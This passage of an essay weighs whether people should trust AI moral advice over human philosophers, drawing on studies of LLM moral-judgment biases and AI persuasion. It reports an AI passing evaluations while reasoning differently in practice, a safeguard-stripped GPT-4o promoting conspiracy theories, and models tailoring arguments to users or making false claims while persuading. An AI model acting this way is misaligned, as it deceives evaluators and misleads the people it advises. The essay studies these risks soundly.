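Supporters of the middle view can reply that people already trust human experts on questions where no one has tested them. Most members of an ethics commission earned their reputations in medicine, law or scholarship, and none has a record of moral verdicts that later events confirmed. Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI safety, where experts disagree so much that some people doubt whether any AI's judgment could be good enough. He says human researchers would have exactly the same problem if they did the work themselves. The objection might show that the risk is high, but not that AIs would do worse than human researchers.

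This is a good reply to anyone who demands that an AI prove itself on uncheckable questions but does not demand the same of a human. It is a weaker argument for deference, because people usually extend their trust only to closely related questions. The family of an unconscious patient will trust a doctor's estimate of his chances of recovery, but may not defer to her on whether to end his treatment. Hardly anyone would adopt a physicist's opinion of the death penalty because she is good at physics. By that standard, an excellent record in forecasting and mathematics would justify relying on an AI's forecasts of a policy's effects, and perhaps on its account of which moral arguments are inconsistent, but not on its choice between totalism and a critical-level theory.

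People also have more to go on when they trust another human. An employer who gives a job applicant a week's trial learns something about how she will behave in situations that did not come up, because the employer has known many people and has a sense of which qualities tend to go together. Greenblatt observes that such trials work fairly well for humans, but that people are much less familiar with how abilities and motives combine in AI systems. Developers may also vary abilities and motives more widely than they ever vary among humans. A conscientious accountant is probably not indifferent to cruelty, but nobody has comparable experience of which traits usually accompany forecasting skill in an AI.

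## Shared human nature

An employer can guess how an applicant will behave partly because both are human, and a layperson who consults a philosopher has a similar advantage. She and the philosopher have roughly the same faculties and feelings, and both will grow old, lose people they love and live under whatever rules their society adopts. If she has thought hard about a moral question, her view is some evidence of what he would conclude after the same reflection.

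Suppose a man promised his dying father never to sell the family farm, but he can no longer afford to keep it. He asks a philosopher who has spent years thinking about promises to the dead. Like him, she first felt that nothing could cancel such a promise, but she now thinks it lapses when keeping it would ruin the living. Suppose she has a 60% chance of holding this view if he would come to share it on reflection, and a 30% chance if he would not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so if he previously thought he had an even chance of coming to share the view, he should now put that chance at two in three. These figures are invented, but the ratio is above 1 because the two have so much in common.

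A chatbot that gives the same advice has never had a father. If its answer is unrelated to what motivates people, the ratio is close to 1, and the advice is almost no evidence of the man's considered opinion. But a system trained on millions of people's accounts of promises, farms and grief might predict that opinion better than the philosopher can.

### If morality depends on human attitudes

On some theories, moral truths depend on human attitudes, such as what people would value after full reflection. Evidence about the man's considered view is then also evidence about what he ought to do. On these theories, an adviser that reasoned flawlessly from starting points humans don't share would not be answering the question of what he ought to do.

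Other philosophers think that moral questions, like mathematical ones, have answers that any good enough reasoner could find. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number would convince any being able to follow it. If ethics is like that, the fact that a philosopher is human matters only as evidence of how reliable she is, and a nonhuman who reasoned better would be a better adviser. Humans cannot check which of these two theories is right, so a user cannot safely assume either.

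Some philosophers think an AI lacks something that any moral judge needs. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) claims that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presuppose human feelings and perceptions that AI lacks. But someone can lack a feeling and still know a great deal about what provokes it. A woman deaf from birth who had studied thousands of listeners' reports could probably predict which chords other people would find harsh. Her predictions about a newly invented instrument would be less reliable, but she could test them by playing it to listeners.

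An AI's predictions about digital minds are harder to test. If morality depends on what people would value after long reflection, their first reactions do not settle moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could verify what they would value under ideal conditions, but surveys can only show what people value now, and nobody has yet done the reflection.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

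In his January 2026 essay, Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that some philosophy, especially ethics, has no objectively correct method. He describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learned what "honest" means from dealing with one another, but it is not obvious what honesty requires of a system that can predict how a listener will react to every possible phrasing. Philosophers revise their intuitions about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Two people who do this carefully may still reach different conclusions.

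Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the question of whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want that practice extended in a particular way because that way is theirs, even if they cannot say exactly what it is. He therefore calls the skill he wants AIs to have "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection, rather than "correct" philosophy. Teaching it may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. He suspects that the same is true outside ethics, for example when people ask whether an everyday concept still applies once science has changed their picture of the world.

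Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability for this kind of philosophy from its disposition to do it. An anthropologist may know how a village's elders would settle a land dispute, yet settle it differently if the villagers made her the judge. Similarly, an AI might know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case but not be guided by that knowledge. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability more or less by default, because a system better than humans at everything would be better at this too. He worries more about disposition. Passing a philosophy exam would not settle that worry, since an AI could predict what its examiners would endorse and then reason differently about a real policy.

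Carlsmith considers whether disposition might be especially hard to secure in ethics. If a subject has one privileged way of reasoning, training in other subjects may instil it, but there might be no similar way to instil habits of thought that are peculiar to humans. He finds this argument plausible but is unsure how much difference it makes.

He also thinks that people in AI safety sometimes exaggerate how human an AI's philosophy has to be. An AI with a slightly foreign concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", might behave honestly in every case that matters in practice. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to recognise that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. People also often make philosophical mistakes, most of which can be corrected later.

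One exception is lasting mistakes, and Carlsmith mentions early decisions about colonising space and about governing the world after advanced AI. Another is manipulation, because humans don't understand well where it begins and an AI may be unable to ask them without influencing the answer. These cases tend to lie at the edges of human concepts, so small differences in how an AI understands a concept could matter a great deal.

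Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers first build safe AIs for work that does not require such human-like thinking. Those AIs would then help with the sensitive questions by making later systems more human-like, helping to create software copies of human minds, or finding ways to rely on ordinary human judgment. If he is right, shared human nature matters most for the lasting decisions that Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to take over, and least for everyday advice.

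### Human authorship as evidence

In a July 2026 post that Daily Nous quoted at length, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that a human philosopher's name is evidence of quality. He used this argument to explain why he does not want AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject AI-written papers.

Schwitzgebel's argument is about "evidence about evidence". An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities she may not know she has, and these influence a reader along with the argument. He adds that an expert who approves an AI's draft has not done the same work. She can easily accept an approximate word that is already on the page, and may never notice that she would have chosen a different one. Mills makes a related point in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, that someone who tries to write about a subject he does not understand soon discovers that he does not understand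 it. He can miss that warning if he has the text generated for him.

One Daily Nous reader's experience fits the argument. He had always assumed that a difficult passage by a philosopher would make sense if he kept at it, but when he could not follow something Claude had written, he had no confidence that there was anything to understand.

Other readers objected. Dale Miller agreed that human authorship helps him choose among unpublished papers online, but thought publication in the journal *Ethics* was such strong evidence of quality that authorship would then matter much less. A logician replied that published papers vary greatly, and that an author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee. Miller granted that he would prefer a paper by a philosopher he respects, but was less sure that he should prefer one by an unknown human to one by an AI.

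Eli Alshanetsky accepted the value of an expert's word choice but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication. Journals have no public way to verify it, so the rule would depend on pledges and guesswork and would favour people editors already trust. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), an editor of the journal *Bioethics* reports that some authors now submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week, and that only some acknowledge using AI. As this spreads, a human name on a paper becomes weaker evidence that a human did the thinking.

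Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He noted that when a mathematician using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 announced a counterexample to another old conjecture, other mathematicians set about checking it. Patrick Lin answered that philosophers usually cannot check claims this way, so reading AI-written philosophy is more likely to waste their time. Braham replied that they can check some claims, such as Kant's claim that his formulations of the supreme moral principle are equivalent. Each seems to be right about some questions, but Lin's answer applies to most of the questions on which laypeople would want to defer.

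Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models also needs evidence. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher Daniel Greco says the submissions that strike him as AI-written tend to go on for pages saying very little. But he might not notice that a good submission was AI-written. Human experts may still think differently from models long after they stop thinking better than them. If morality depends on human attitudes, that difference gives the man with the farm a reason to prefer the philosopher even if the AI reasons more carefully.

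### Errors that philosophers share with laypeople

Because philosophers have human faculties, they also make human mistakes. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order in which certain well-known cases were presented affected moral philosophers' judgments as much as laypeople's. The cases included trolley problems and cases of moral luck, such as two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom happens to hit somebody. Horvath and Wiegmann report in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that the effect remained even after Schwitzgebel and Cushman allowed for reflection, self-reported expertise and familiarity with the cases.

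Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann then tested five other kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople in a large online study. In one case, Carl sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make noises that would result in "the five swimmers being saved", while others read that the noises would result in "the fisherman being killed". All participants knew that both would happen.

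Across the five cases, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The biggest effect came from an example by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in which people's choice between a safe and a risky option depends on whether the description mentions lives saved or lives lost. In the shark case, the wording significantly influenced only the laypeople, which Horvath and Wiegmann count as a real advantage for the philosophers. However, Wiegmann acknowledged to Schwitzgebel that this result would not stay significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

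These findings weaken the case for treating philosophers as experts, but they support the idea that a philosopher's mind works much like a layperson's. Even if morality depends on human attitudes, the findings do not show that such errors are harmless. On reflection, hardly anyone would endorse giving a man's death less weight because a sentence mentioned the swimmers instead. As Horvath replied to one reader, biases can hide people's own moral commitments from them.

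A mind without these biases might therefore judge better, but it is hard to decide which human tendencies are biases. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, and suggests judging each one by how well it performs in practice. This is sensible advice for forecasting, where researchers can count the errors, but in ethics they usually cannot. For example, most parents care more about their own child than about a stranger's. An AI without that partiality might be fairer than any human, or it might miss something that matters, and researchers could not tell which from its results.

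### Moral judgments of language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they might share human intuitions even though they don't live human lives. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work, which found that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. Researchers can also detect moral categories in a model's internal activity, although nobody explicitly taught it those categories. But models sometimes endorse a principle and then contradict it when judging particular cases.

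However, more capable models do not always make moral judgments closer to people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' reactions to 116 short moral scenarios with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Among each company's models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human answers. They may judge worse, or they may avoid some mistakes common among Americans, and the comparison cannot show which.

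In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models and 285 Americans 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome, they were more inclined than people to do nothing. A second study with 490 participants confirmed this and found that, unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice about the same act. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that both tendencies persisted in more realistic situations.

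In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) could alter models' answers with an even smaller change, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not stand.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) tried to separate a model's moral stance from the effects of the answer format. Huang gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in about 1.35 million trials, independently varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels. A consistent respondent who says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a format bias of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 and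 a preference for the answer printed last for 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no format bias, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict, whatever words expressed it.

Huang also asked the models to rate each course of action on a scale, under many different wordings, and here their views were fairly stable. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. Format had only a small effect on Claude Opus 5's answers at its highest reasoning setting. So a user who asks a model to answer in its own words will probably get its stable view, although Huang warns that a coherent view does not prove moral competence.

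Wording can lead both philosophers and models into error, but people are better able to allow for its effect on philosophers. They know from long experience that other people respond to how a choice is presented. Few users would suspect that a chatbot's moral verdict depended on whether "no" came last in the list of answers.

### Agreement for different reasons

Even a model that reliably gives the human answer may give different reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), human annotators and several models judged 500 short moral cases, with three annotators per case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% or 89% of the cases. The researchers then compared the reasons people and models selected from fixed lists.

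In one case, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because he has stolen the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the cases about duties and excuses, people most often judged the excuse irrelevant (38% of the time), but the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Annotators cited promise-keeping more than any other reason in these cases, and models cited it far less. An AI that told the man to keep his father's farm might therefore be responding to something other than his promise, and its advice might differ from the philosopher's if the details changed.

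The table shows how much the chosen reasons overlap, where 1 means identical choices. The final column also includes four smaller models that anyone can download.

| Reasons compared | Two humans | Two leading models | A human and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why an everyday act is wrong | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Which moral principle a duty case involves | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
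| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

People's reasons overlapped slightly more with other people's than with a model's, as the argument from shared nature predicts. The larger difference was that the leading models' choices of moral principles were much more alike than people's. Machidon and colleagues caution that they used only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and that the reasons a model gives may not be what produces its answer.

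Models' answers to a single question can also vary less than people's. In a pilot for *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude evaluated someone who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. Both models condemned the speaker, as most people had in an earlier study. Claude usually gave the speaker the lowest possible rating. People often called the remark "sexist", while the models tended to use words such as "outdated".

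Models also seem to lack some of the darker parts of human nature. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) tested models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.1 by having them answer questions about motives and character as simulated people. A tendency to overlook malice might make an adviser kinder, but it would be a handicap if the man asked whether spite was his brother's reason for urging him to sell the farm.

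### How much humans differ from one another

The argument from shared nature is strongest when the adviser and the person advised are alike, but humans can be very different. Schwitzgebel (2026) observes that people's values vary with how they live, so a farmer's values will differ from a professor's or an athlete's, and sees no point in trying to separate their ethical values neatly from their other values. The philosopher in the farm example may never have worked land that her grandparents cleared. If she would have reached her view about promises whether or not the farmer would come to share it, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, as it would for an AI whose answers had nothing to do with human concerns. Carlsmith accepts that people might endorse different ways of doing philosophy even after reflection, and compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whom an AI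 should be aligned to.

An AI might do better than the philosopher, since it could question the farmer at length and reason from his own starting points. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to what they can infer about the user's identity. An AI that did this could tell the farmer what farmers usually think, in words he found natural, and he might mistake that for the conclusion he would have reached after years of thought.

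## Limits on how well human experts persuade

A human adviser might also talk the farmer into a conclusion he would never have reached alone, but most people are not very good at this. That helps the farmer, because if an adviser can seldom make a bad case sound good, the fact that her case sounds good is some evidence that it is good.

### What being convinced is worth

Suppose Nadia belongs to a debating club where a coin decides which side she defends, so her choice of side is no evidence of which side is right. She convinces one listener of 60% of the true claims she defends and 20% of the false ones. For him, being convinced by Nadia has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, which should move a belief from 50% to 75%. Equivalently, if she defends 100 true claims and 100 false ones, she convinces him of 60 true claims and 20 false ones, so 75% of what she convinces him of is true.

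Her clubmate Omar convinces the same listener of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so being convinced by Omar should raise a 50% belief only to about 51%. The listener may feel surer after hearing Omar than after hearing Nadia, but if Omar argues for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 90 of the 185 beliefs the listener gets from him are false.

Omar's failures are more informative than his successes. He fails with 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a failure should lower a 50% belief to 33%. Nadia's failures are equally informative, because she fails with 40% of true claims and 80% of false ones, which is the same ratio. But she fails 60% of the time and Omar only 7.5% of the time, so the listener seldom learns much from Omar.

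Being persuasive does not by itself make Omar a bad guide. If he convinced the listener of 95% of true claims and only 30% of false ones, he would be much more informative than Nadia. His successes would be slightly stronger evidence than hers, and a failure would lower a 50% belief to about 7%. A debater who convinced people of only 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones would be no use as a guide. Human limits help a listener only if they make false claims harder to defend than true ones. That is plausible, since someone defending a falsehood has to explain away awkward facts, and many people lack the ingenuity to do so.

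The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes meeting arguers like Omar. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals devastating, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals devastating too. He stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another. Alexander concluded that his sense of a good argument was worthless in ancient history and that he should accept what the professors say.

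### How far philosophers' arguments move people

Nobody has measured rates like Nadia's for philosophers, but researchers have measured how much philosophical arguments change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. Each group could also watch a video. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

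Among students who studied the ethics of meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% before the class on meat to 45% afterwards. The other group's share stayed at 52%. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of those who had studied the ethics of meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change in purchases, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating it about as often. His two co-authors, who had taught the topic, expected a fall. Purchases did fall, but the study does not show that the argument itself was the cause, because vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions of meat, some of them told students what they ate, and the optional video contained footage of factory farms. A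 follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the exercise with 730 students in three classes, half of whom also watched such a video, and meat-eating fell again.

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), by Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, reports four experiments that compared the effects on charitable giving of philosophical arguments, a story about a child whose life donations had improved, and control texts such as a passage from a school physics book. Moving stories seemed to raise giving, but the researchers' early arguments did not. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman then offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for a charity of the winner's choice, for an argument that would persuade online research participants to donate more of a surprise bonus than a control group did.

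The contest rules excluded stories, vivid descriptions and mentions of real people or events because the organisers wanted to test relatively dry philosophical argument (Schwitzgebel 2024, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity*). They received 90 entries, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioural economists. Several entries raised giving, and one reader of the results estimated that the five leading arguments raised it by around 45% on average. The winner, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, was not clearly better than two of the others.

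So a good philosophical argument can change some people's conduct by a moderate amount, though many attempts fail. A philosopher's success in persuading people could therefore be evidence that the conclusion is true, but these results don't show that it is. The students and donors heard arguments for conclusions that many ethicists accept. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would also have to give them equally skilful arguments for false conclusions, and on most moral questions nobody knows for certain which conclusions are false.

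### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence that AI persuades better than skilled humans comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. All the human persuaders except the random laypeople could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

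| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional fundraising canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a practice partner | 9.7 |
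| AI systems | An instruction to supply information | 13 to 14 |

During their coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the researchers' 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness was higher than the AI's average.

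The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

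In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than a control group, and those who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave about 7p more than the control group. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. These results may not apply to someone who consults a chatbot every week, because the researchers have not tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

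These experiments tested persuasion on political opinions and donations. The AI's lead might be smaller in population ethics, where it would have fewer facts to supply, though listeners would also have fewer facts to resist with. None of the experiments compared an AI's persuasiveness with a philosopher's on a philosophical question, so the size of any difference there is unknown.

### Arguing for true and false claims

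Whether an AI that is more persuasive than Nadia is also like Omar depends on how well it argues for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In the first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The researchers told the AI to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others. Across all the paper's experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

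Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The difference in size was not statistically significant, and the ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. On average, the AI was about as good at leading people away from the truth as towards it.

Large changes of mind were more informative. The AI moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If a coin flip decided which side the AI argued, a shift that large would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and the listener could be about 70% confident that the AI had argued for the truth. Part of this gap may be an artefact of the scale, however, because participants started at 55 out of 100 on average, which left more room for belief to fall by 40 points than to rise.

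### Persuasion by true information

Perhaps AI persuades well because it tells people things that are true and relevant. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. In the study, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models were told to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

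The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling one model to make things up led it to make more false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive.

But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product of making more claims, and may not be what persuades people, but listeners hear more of them either way.

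In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Developers can make AI less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues instructed the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points when arguing against them, but increased belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for them. In some conversations it refused to argue for the theory, or ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without this instruction, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied.

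True statements can also mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for a conspiracy theory increased belief, by 10.7 points in the first experiment. The AI could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. Such selection is the more worrying possibility in philosophy. A chatbot defending totalism could accurately report ten objections to critical-level theories, mention none of the objections to totalism, and still pass a fact-check. A listener who did not know the literature could not tell what was missing. A chatbot defending a critical-level theory could do the reverse and might be just as convincing.

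### Discounting a known persuader

A listener who knows how persuasive Omar is can allow for it. When Omar convinces him, he can remind himself that Omar nearly always does, and move his belief by one point instead of 45. People could discount AI's arguments in the same way, much as they do sales pitches.

There is little sign that people find a message more persuasive when they think a human, rather than an AI, wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found the same with moral advice. They gave 189 people in the United Kingdom advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers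 told half the participants that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. Participants considered Shields more reliable than the AI, but the advice influenced both groups equally.

In a second study, 490 participants asked a chatbot for advice on other problems before it advised them on a moral dilemma. The researchers had instructed it to give some participants useless answers to those earlier problems. It told one who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant would help. Participants rated this chatbot far below the useful one, yet its sensible-looking advice on the dilemma changed their answers just as much. Goldman thinks a track record may be a layperson's best evidence, but these participants seem to have ignored the chatbot's.

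In a third study, plainly absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive, but good reasons made it no more persuasive than giving no reasons. People apparently checked only whether the advice seemed good enough, which would protect them from a bad arguer but do little against a skilful one.

Experience with AI may help people discount its arguments. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, frequent users of AI changed their minds less, although people who trusted AI more changed theirs more. But even a perfectly disciplined listener needs to know how much to discount an argument. He can allow for Omar's persuasiveness because he knows that Omar convinces him of 90% of false claims. Researchers can estimate this rate for an AI arguing about conspiracy theories because they know which theories are false. They cannot estimate it for population ethics without knowing which theory is true,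 so they would have to assume that the rate on checkable questions applies there too.

The listener could instead ignore the AI's arguments, as Alexander ignores new theories of the early Bronze Age. This protects him from false conclusions but also keeps him from true ones, and he adds that only people who have not learned this caution will discover that something basic is wrong. Ignoring arguments also works best in fields with a trustworthy consensus. Alexander can defer to archaeology professors, but someone wondering about population ethics would find philosophers divided.

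### An AI on the other side

An AI can argue people out of false beliefs that another AI argued them into. After an AI had persuaded participants of a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation with an AI then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

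This is good evidence that AI-induced beliefs are not hard to correct, at least right away. But the researchers had told participants which conversation to distrust, and the facts supported the second AI. Someone who hears two chatbots disagree about a digital mind's moral status isn't told which to distrust, and may believe whichever he heard last, as Alexander did with the rebuttals.

A rival could still help by making false claims harder to defend. Suppose that when an opponent answers Omar, his chance of convincing a listener falls from 95% to 80% for true claims and from 90% to 50% for false ones. Being convinced by him would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.6, so a listener who started at 50% should move to about 62%. This works only if the listener can recognize a flaw once someone points it out. With a conspiracy theory he often can, because the flaw is a false factual claim that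 he could look up. In population ethics, even expert readers disagree about which of the alleged flaws are real.

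## Incentives that outsiders can see

A listener who cannot tell which side has the better argument can still ask what each side stands to gain. Interests and biases are among Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and laypeople find them easier to judge than arguments. A patient doesn't need to know any medicine to understand that a surgeon may earn more if she operates.

### What an expert stands to gain or lose

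Suppose a surgeon earns a fee for each operation and recommends surgery to 90% of the patients who need it and 50% of those who don't. Her advice to operate has a likelihood ratio of 90/50, or 1.8, so a patient who thought he had an even chance of needing surgery should raise that to about 64%. If she advises against surgery, he should lower it to about 17%, because she gives that advice to only 10% of the patients who need an operation and 50% of those who don't. He will not know these figures, but he knows the fee gives her a reason to recommend surgery, so he can give more weight to advice against it, which loses her a fee.

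Other incentives push the surgeon towards good advice. If she operates needlessly, she may lose her licence or have to pay damages, and colleagues may stop sending her patients. Disclosure rules can also require her to reveal payments that her patients would not otherwise discover.

Penalties for bad advice work only if somebody can find out that the advice was bad. A second surgeon can check the first one's advice against the scan. But a philosopher who tells a government that digital minds have no moral status has no licence to lose, and nobody could prove in court that she was wrong. Her colleagues may think less of her for a careless argument, but they may admire a careful argument for a false conclusion. When a question cannot be checked, laypeople can look for incentives that favour a particular answer, such as consultancy fees from an AI company, but they cannot count on a human expert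 having much to lose if she is wrong.

### A drug trial paid for by the drug's maker

Pharmaceutical companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. Under the guidelines in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should name a trial's funders and describe exactly what the funders did. One example is a trial report disclosing that the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, and writing the report. A doctor who reads this has reason to be wary, even if she can find no mistake in the trial.

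The best pooled evidence supports her. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the sponsor's product 1.34 times as often as other studies did. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 67 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored studies also reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

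A standard assessment of the trials' methods would not have exposed the problem. Sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random or keeping track of them, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Knowing who funded a trial gave readers information that assessing its methods did not.

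*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same drugs with different funders, because companies might sponsor trials of better drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three others. Across the trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Most of this difference came from publication bias, because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. The difference shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

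The effect of funding may vary between fields. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no link between conflicts of interest and results favouring the funder in 178 trials of hand surgery. However, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by companies alone and 80% of those funded by companies jointly with others.

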